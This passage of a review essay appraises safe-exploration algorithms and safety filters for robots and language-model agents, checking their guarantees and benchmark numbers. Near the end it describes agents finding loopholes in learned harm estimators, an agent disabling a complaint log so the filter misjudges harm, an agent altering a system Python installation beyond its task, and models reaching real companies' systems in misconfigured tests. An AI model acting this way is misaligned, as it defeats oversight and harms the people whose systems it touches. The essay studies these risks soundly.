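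The version for images departs from the theorem in several ways. An ensemble of recurrent networks compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. The algorithm adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ to the cost at each step instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics. A large enough $\lambda$ would make the penalised cost an upper bound on the true cost if the model were calibrated, but As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by experiment. The optimiser's guarantee that the policy stays within the constraint during training requires unbiased estimates of the costs and their gradients, which the networks can't be shown to provide.

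A network with random weights can't certify anything useful, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. That is 4% of the 5 million training steps, or 200 full episodes. As and colleagues compare this to gathering data under supervision. On a real robot, someone would have to make those episodes safe by other means.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and cart-pole for ten episodes without incurring any cost, while a version that planned with the mean model was unsafe. The image experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode. ActSafe had much lower costs than three other algorithms and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In another set of tasks, where rewards were rare, it broke the constraint once.

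Some of this success is due to the optimiser. When As and colleagues replaced it with a standard method for constrained problems, the agent no longer met the constraint throughout learning, even with the same kind of model and initial data. In another experiment, they trained the agent in one simulator for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor gear and the floor's damping. Without the special optimiser and the uncertainty penalty, the agent did not always remain safe after the change. The penalty seems to help when conditions change. However, the experiment measured costs and did not test whether the ensemble's error bounds contained the true next states.

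### Falling back on a conservative policy

ActSafe may earn almost nothing while it explores. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE EXPLORATION VIA POLICY PRIORS*, propose SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy that already does the task badly but safely. The cautious policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, SOOPER takes the learning agent's proposed action if

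$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \kappa^i c(x_i, a_i) + \kappa^t\, Q(x_t, a_t) < d ,$$

and otherwise acts according to the cautious policy. The sum is the cost so far, and $\kappa$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes the proposed action now and follows the cautious policy from then on. It includes a penalty for uncertainty at every step.

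Suppose the limit is 10 and discounting is negligible. If the cost so far is 4, the predicted future cost is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9, so the agent may proceed. If the agent then enters less familiar conditions and the penalty rises to 4, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

The agent trains inside its learned model, where a simulated run ends whenever this rule would switch to the cautious policy. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can do better by itself, which addresses Koller and colleagues' objection that filters and learning agents work against each other. A bonus for uncertain state-action pairs makes the agent explore while it does the task.

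Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, assuming a calibrated model. This claim appears to be too strong for noisy systems, even with a perfect model. Suppose the limit is 10 and the proposed action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The cautious policy would incur a cost of 2 from one state and 16 from the other. The average is 9, so the rule allows the action. Half of the runs then reach the worse state and incur a cost of 16. The other half still have most of their budget left, so the rule allows another risky action with an expected cost of 9. The average over all runs is then 12.5. The problem doesn't arise with deterministic dynamics, because chance can't leave a run with spare budget for another risky action.

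A second theorem limits the total reward lost during learning, compared with an agent that knew the best safe policy from the start. Over $N$ episodes, the loss grows at most in proportion to $\gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore tends to zero only if $\gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, which holds for very smooth kernels but not for many rougher ones.

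The theorem's penalty for uncertainty is also extremely large. It multiplies the model's standard deviation by

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w} ,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is at least the largest cost of a single step. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\kappa = 0.99$, four state coordinates, $\beta = 7.6$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 22,600. A standard deviation of only 0.001 would add 23 to the estimated cost at every step, so a filter with a limit of 25 would hardly ever let the agent act.

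The SOOPER experiments used an ensemble of networks and five random seeds. In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER met the constraints throughout learning in all five, and no other algorithm that met them performed clearly better. It also stayed within the limit on a cart-pole task with camera images and on a navigation task where the cautious policy came from 2 million recorded transitions.

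Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, similar to the one in Vignola and colleagues' experiment. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the agent roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the measured cost within its limit. The car is fast, and its sensors and motors respond with a delay, so this is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator.

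### Learning the filter as well

ActSafe and SOOPER limit the average cost of an episode, which is a weak safeguard against a crash. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm meant to avoid any failure at any step. It doesn't need a backup controller and learns its own safety filter from a list of forbidden states and some initial data.

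Eisele and colleagues train an ensemble of seven networks to learn the dynamics. They define a "certain" region as the set of state-action pairs where the networks' disagreement is below a threshold. The filter then trains entirely inside the learned model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the simulated system is safe and inside the certain region. If the system becomes unsafe or leaves that region, the run ends with a penalty of 100, so the filter learns to treat unfamiliar conditions as failures.

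For each state, the filter divides the possible actions into two parts with a straight boundary and allows only one part. If an action has several coordinates, each between −1 and 1, the filter chooses a vector $u$ of length less than 1, and the permitted actions are those with

$$w^\top a \ge (2\|u\| - 1)\,\|w\|_1, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|} ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates. The direction of $u$ determines which side to allow, and its length determines how much to forbid. For a single action coordinate, $u = 0.75$ allows only actions of at least 0.5. If the control policy proposes 0.2, the system applies 0.5. A small penalty on the length of $u$ discourages the filter from forbidding more than it has to. The control policy then acts in the real environment under this filter, and its data enlarge the certain region for the next round.

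This method comes less close to certifying safety than the others. No theorem covers the real system, and no proof shows that the actions the filter allows are safe even in the model. Training stops once simulated runs with the filter stop getting longer. Eisele and colleagues prove that the filter's value function gives a lower bound on the expected time before failure. For example, a value of 90 implies an average of at least 298 steps before failure. But the true value function is unknown, so another network has to estimate it.

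Dyna-SAuR was tested with ten seeds on two simulated systems, a cart-pole that had to move close to the end of its track and the walking robot with 17 state coordinates. The cart-pole failed at most once per seed. On both systems, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other algorithms. It matched or exceeded the reward of the two with safety mechanisms, but earned less than the one without.

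The failure counts exclude any failures while collecting the initial data, which came from a stabilising controller with random disturbances and no safety constraints. The cart-pole needed 30,000 steps of this data. The walking robot needed 4 million, as many as in 100 rounds of later training. The certain region also grew less for the walking robot, and its reward stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exploring in many dimensions.

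### Does low disagreement mean low error?

Eisele and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole by comparing predictions from the models in the first five rounds of one training run with the simulator's actual next states. They used two cross-sections of the state space, each a grid of 81 by 81 states with 32 random actions per state, which gave about 2.1 million comparisons across the five rounds. Every state-action pair inside the certain region had a prediction error below 0.01. The models were also accurate in a much larger area outside it, so the threshold was cautious.

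A filter needs this property, and many of the tested pairs were probably unlike any in the data. However, the test covered only one run of a system with four state coordinates. In one cross-section the pole was upright and at rest, and in the other the cart was at rest in the centre, so neither included a fast-moving cart with a falling pole. The test also looked only one step ahead. If each step added an error of 0.01 and magnified the existing error by 5%, the total could reach about 2 after 50 steps, while the pole may tilt by at most 0.42 radians. The controller can correct some of this error because the filter receives the real state at every step, but the filter learned what is safe from long simulated runs.

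Gaussian processes can be badly calibrated too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses them in a filter. The filter allows an action only if a known linear backup controller could safely return the system to its safe set within $N$ steps, and it checks the return path with ellipsoids computed by moment matching. The paper's theorem assumes that the model is calibrated and that its predictions stay close to Gaussian. In the experiments, the model learned its length-scales from the data, and there were violations early in training, before it was well calibrated. By the end of training, the filter had stopped them in all ten tasks.

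The paper's numerical bounds are too favourable even with a calibrated model. The permitted risk per step is apparently 0.01%, although the paper gives a figure ten times smaller in places. Goodall and Belardinelli size the ellipsoids at 3.72 standard deviations, a value that comes from a one-dimensional Gaussian. The cart-pole has four coordinates, so an ellipsoid of this size contains 99.2% of the distribution instead of 99.99%.

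Their hardest task was a hopping robot with 11 observed coordinates. The filter overrode the learning agent at every step, so the robot stayed upright but never hopped. A filter with a strict proof can therefore be useless on a complicated robot if the backup controller's safe set is too small. Learned filters and fallback policies are appealing in large part because they could avoid this problem.

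### What carries over from the theory?

The design of ActSafe and of Wendl and colleagues' algorithm carries over to neural networks, but the guarantee does not, because it requires a calibrated model and nobody has proved that the ensembles are calibrated. In both algorithms, the agent seeks out uncertainty while a pessimistic estimate of the cost limits what it may do, and in both cases the costs were low. Wendl and colleagues describe the race-car experiment as evidence that their theory translates to the real world. ActSafe "transfers directly" from Gaussian processes to images, according to As and colleagues, but they also describe the use of their ideas in large problems as heuristic.

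A good result on the race car doesn't show that the missing assumption holds. The car might also have stayed within its limit because the cautious policy was good, the limit was generous, or the tyres were the only danger and the agent soon learned to avoid them. Comparisons with less cautious versions are more informative. They show that allowing for disagreement within an ensemble reduces violations, which is a good reason to use one, but they don't bound the probability of a violation.

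### How much can a few clean runs show?

The experiments differ in what they count as a violation and in what the agent had before counting began:

| System | Seeds | Safety measure | Violations during learning | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe with images | 5 or 10 | Average cost per episode | At least one | 200,000 steps without safety penalties |
| SOOPER | 5 | Average cost per episode | None reported | A cautious policy |
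| Dyna-SAuR | 10 | Failure at any step | At most one per seed on the cart-pole, more than zero overall | 30,000 or 4 million steps without safety constraints |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | 5 | Failure at any step | Some early, none at the end | A backup controller and its safe set |

SOOPER's clean record is not better than Dyna-SAuR's record of a few failures, because SOOPER's limit on average cost allows some collisions. If each unsafe step in Safety Gym adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Only SOOPER's results include a real machine, and safety was again measured as an average there.

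An average over a small number of episodes can also miss rare disasters. As and colleagues estimated each policy's cost from 50 episodes. A policy that costs 1,000 in 3% of episodes and nothing in the rest has an expected cost of 30, which exceeds the limit of 25. But 50 episodes have a 22% chance of including no costly ones, which would make the estimated cost zero. SOOPER's simulated experiments used 128 episodes, which reduces this chance to 2%.

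All the episodes of one seed depend on the same sequence of models and policies, so for a claim about the whole learning process, the number of independent trials is the number of seeds. If five learning runs contain no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such runs would contain one. With ten violation-free runs, this bound falls to 26%. Changing the seed changes only the random numbers, not the robot or the task, so these bounds apply only to repetitions of the same experiment.

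Showing that fewer than 1% of learning runs contain a violation would take 299 runs without one. This is feasible in simulation. A Dyna-SAuR run takes about 8 GPU hours for the cart-pole and 24 for the walking robot, so 299 runs would take about 2,400 and 7,200 GPU hours. Eisele and colleagues used 9,791 GPU hours for the whole project, including development. On a real race car, 299 learning runs would be far more expensive, and each would put the car at risk.

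## Can the same check be applied to general AI agents?

An AI agent built on a language model acts by writing messages and calling tools, such as a web browser or a file manager. Suppose an agent manages a company's documents. Its proposed action is the next message or tool call, such as a command to publish a report. The dynamics are how computers and people respond, and the learned model predicts those responses. The constraint is a definition of harm, which here would include releasing private data. A safety filter could block any action whose predicted probability of harm is above a limit.

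A safety check for general AI agents also needs to look ahead. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

Other parts of the method have no good counterpart for general agents. A thermometer measures the tank's whole state, while an agent sees only a small part of a company's computers and almost nothing of what its employees are thinking. The tank's error bounds also require a limit on how sharply the response can change between similar actions, and nobody knows a useful such limit for software or social interactions. An extra space in a delete command can change its target from one folder to the whole disk, and one word can turn an estimate in an email into a binding offer.

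General AI agents have only a partial counterpart to the backup controller. An agent can often refuse to act or ask a person, but that doesn't undo what it has already done. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent changed a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. This can break other services that depend on the old version. If it does, stopping won't fix them, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

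### A cautious maximum over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the smoothness assumption with a prior over complete theories of the world. Each theory $\tau$ assigns a probability to every possible set of observations $D$ and a probability of harm, $P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$, to every proposed action in its context $x$. The set of theories may be infinite but must be countable. One of them, $\tau^*$, is true, but nobody knows which. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the theories that predicted the data well.

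Suppose three theories remain for the command to publish the report:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft contains no private data | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It may contain a few names | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| It contains customer records | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 1.45%, so a filter with a 5% limit would allow publication. But if the last theory is true, the real risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues want a bound on the risk under the true theory, whichever it is.

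Their result for independent data uses the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product, here the one about customer records, and takes its probability of harm as the bound. After enough observations,

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D) .$$

The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most probable one with enough data. If a less probable theory then has a larger product of probability and predicted risk of harm, it must predict a higher risk than the true theory does.

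The theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent usually breaks the independence condition, because its actions affect what it observes next. The theorem also requires that the true theory be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of data. It doesn't give the number of observations needed.

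A further theorem drops that condition. The filter ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the remaining set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

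at all times and for every proposed action. In the example, $\alpha = 0.05$ removes the theory about customer records and gives a bound of 2%, while $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps it and gives 60%.

The proof uses the same gambler argument as the error bounds for Gaussian processes. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability therefore stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is high enough to keep the theory in the set.

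### The price of caution

The bound requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. Nobody knows that prior, and it could be tiny for a theory of the whole world. If the prior is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million. A theory with a probability of one in 100 million would then block an action if it predicted disaster.

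More data may not fix the agent's excessive caution. A false theory can agree with the true one about everything the agent has seen and still predict harm from an action that nobody has tried. Its probability relative to the true theory then never falls. For the tank, the kernel makes a sudden spike between two readings implausible. A general agent has no such smoothness bound, so the choice of prior has to make these false theories implausible. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

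Leaving the true theory off the list is dangerous in a different way. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior includes only two theories, that the chance of heads is 70% or that it is 30%. Bengio and colleagues show that here the model will assign almost all the probability to one wrong theory, later to the other, and will keep switching forever.

The experiment tested the bounds on a simulated choice between ten actions. Each action's average reward depended on ten known yes-or-no features and on a hidden list of which features counted, so there were 1,024 possible theories. All had equal prior probabilities. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, which put the agent's goal in conflict with safety. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each filter setting.

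The filter rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a filter that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives no guarantee here unless $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, and a guarantee at the 95% level needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore applies only where the filter was most cautious. For actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of $\alpha$ usually led the filter to underestimate the risk.

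Even with a filter that used the true theory, there were many explosions when the filter allowed a 10% risk at each step, which can add up to a 93% risk over 25 steps. The experiment was also much easier than a real application, because the true theory was on the list and a computer could calculate every probability.

### Can a capable agent search for the model's errors?

Like the uniform error bounds for Gaussian processes, the guarantee for dependent data covers every proposed action at once, so a planner can't weaken it by searching through many actions for one that passes. But nobody can calculate exact probabilities for all theories of the world, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. The selection effect then returns, because an agent that tries enough harmful actions will find some that the network wrongly passes. Another of their open problems is how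 to ensure that the agent has not learned to find such loopholes.

An agent may also interfere with the evidence of harm. Suppose the filter learns about harm from a log of privacy complaints. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the log records it. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. If the agent disables the log, the data will fit the theory about records better, and that theory implies that disabling the log prevents harm.

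The cautious maximum offers some protection. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the set until the log first fails. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the filter can block the first attempt.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader framework with three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification. For the tank, these would be the Gaussian process, the 80 °C limit and the calculation of the safety margin.

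Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A black-box simulator ranks low as a world model, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher. For specifications, a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets ranks below a hand-written formal rule. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to check. Strong guarantees require a verifier that at least measures how much of the range of possible cases it has not covered.

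A proof of this kind shows only that a policy is safe under the world model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a policy with a perfect proof is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the check can require safety under all of them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

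The last reply is right, but stating an assumption doesn't make it precise enough to certify anything useful. If the check has to allow for every plausible human response, it could end up rejecting every plan, as happens with long plans for the tank when the set of possible states grows too large. The argument from dangerous AI shows at most that an accurate model could exist inside such a system. People would still need a version they could inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic model suitable for formal analysis while they learn a predictive one, but this is still a research programme.

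Harm is also much harder to define than a temperature limit. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an agent starts optimising it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them, and rules stricter than necessary. They add that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal specification too. This is a fair defence of the framework against its rivals, but harm still has to be defined.

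Their case is strongest for narrow tasks. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens needs a list of those pathogens, not a general definition of harm. In their self-driving car example, a backup system maintains a smaller set of safety rules when the car leaves the conditions the main model covers. Both examples are much closer to the tank than to an agent with access to a company's email.

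### Tests of predicted consequences

Developers have built filters that predict the consequences of a language-model agent's actions, but these filters don't provide the kind of guarantees that Bengio and colleagues seek. SafePred uses a language model as the world model, which takes the screen contents, the proposed action, the task and a list of safety rules as input, then describes the immediate result and the likely later effects. If the predicted violation is too serious, the agent must propose a different action and revise its plan.

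Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. DreamGuard, the filter of Lin and colleagues, instead uses a small recurrent network that predicts an abstract summary of the next state and scores it for immediate and accumulating danger. Lin and colleagues compared both filters on four other benchmarks with TRACES, which tracks risk over a whole run, and AgentDoG-1.5, which mainly judges the current action. The table gives the share of harmful runs in which a filter raised no alarm (false passes), followed by the share of safe runs in which it did (false refusals):

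| Filter | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | 63.0% / 44.4% | 66.5% / 5.1% | 62.5% / 1.2% | 85.3% / 30.8% |
| TRACES | 3.7% / 33.3% | 65.0% / 20.0% | 83.8% / 21.8% | 27.2% / 36.1% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 44.4% / 59.3% | 23.4% / 19.6% | 74.7% / 1.9% | 63.0% / 0.9% |
| DreamGuard | 3.7% / 3.7% | 23.1% / 29.4% | 25.8% / 13.6% | 22.8% / 9.8% |

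The results for SafePred don't directly contradict its developers' figures, because the benchmarks differ and this comparison counts only alarms, not the improved plans that may follow them. But they show that a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of performance on another. DreamGuard also did best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark its training data came from. All the SafetyDrift percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a test set of about 27 harmful and 27 safe runs. If DreamGuard missed one harmful run in 27, its true rate of false passes could be as high as about 16%.

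DreamGuard sets its alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, using only safe runs. The method can therefore limit false refusals but not false passes, which are the errors a safety certificate is supposed to limit. The limit on false refusals applies only to runs like those in the calibration data, and on AgentDojo false refusals rose to 29.4%.

Lin and colleagues also tested the filter without prediction, scoring the current state instead of the predicted next one. On ASSE-Security, false refusals rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, but false passes rose by only about one percentage point, so prediction mainly helped the filter avoid refusing safe runs.

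In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how such filters affect an agent's overall performance. They tested four language models on simulated digital workflows and household tasks. In the workflows, a filter that could block actions raised the safety score of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of them, by up to 8.4 points, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model but fell for the other three.

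The predictions were often poor. In a separate test of seven prediction models, a model could have high accuracy and still miss many of the risky steps, because most steps were harmless. Several models also missed far more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the field, also warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

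Zhao and colleagues then reversed the filter for one model, so that it blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be harmful. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

They also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment first and gave the filter the real outcome instead of a prediction. The filter then had reliable information about the next step, but the safety score (84.7) and task completion (78.3) were no better than with the language model's predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to checking single actions applies here too, because none of these filters commits the agent to a safe continuation.

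Testing actions in a copy also requires the copy to be isolated from the real world. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so this isolation is an assumption that can fail.
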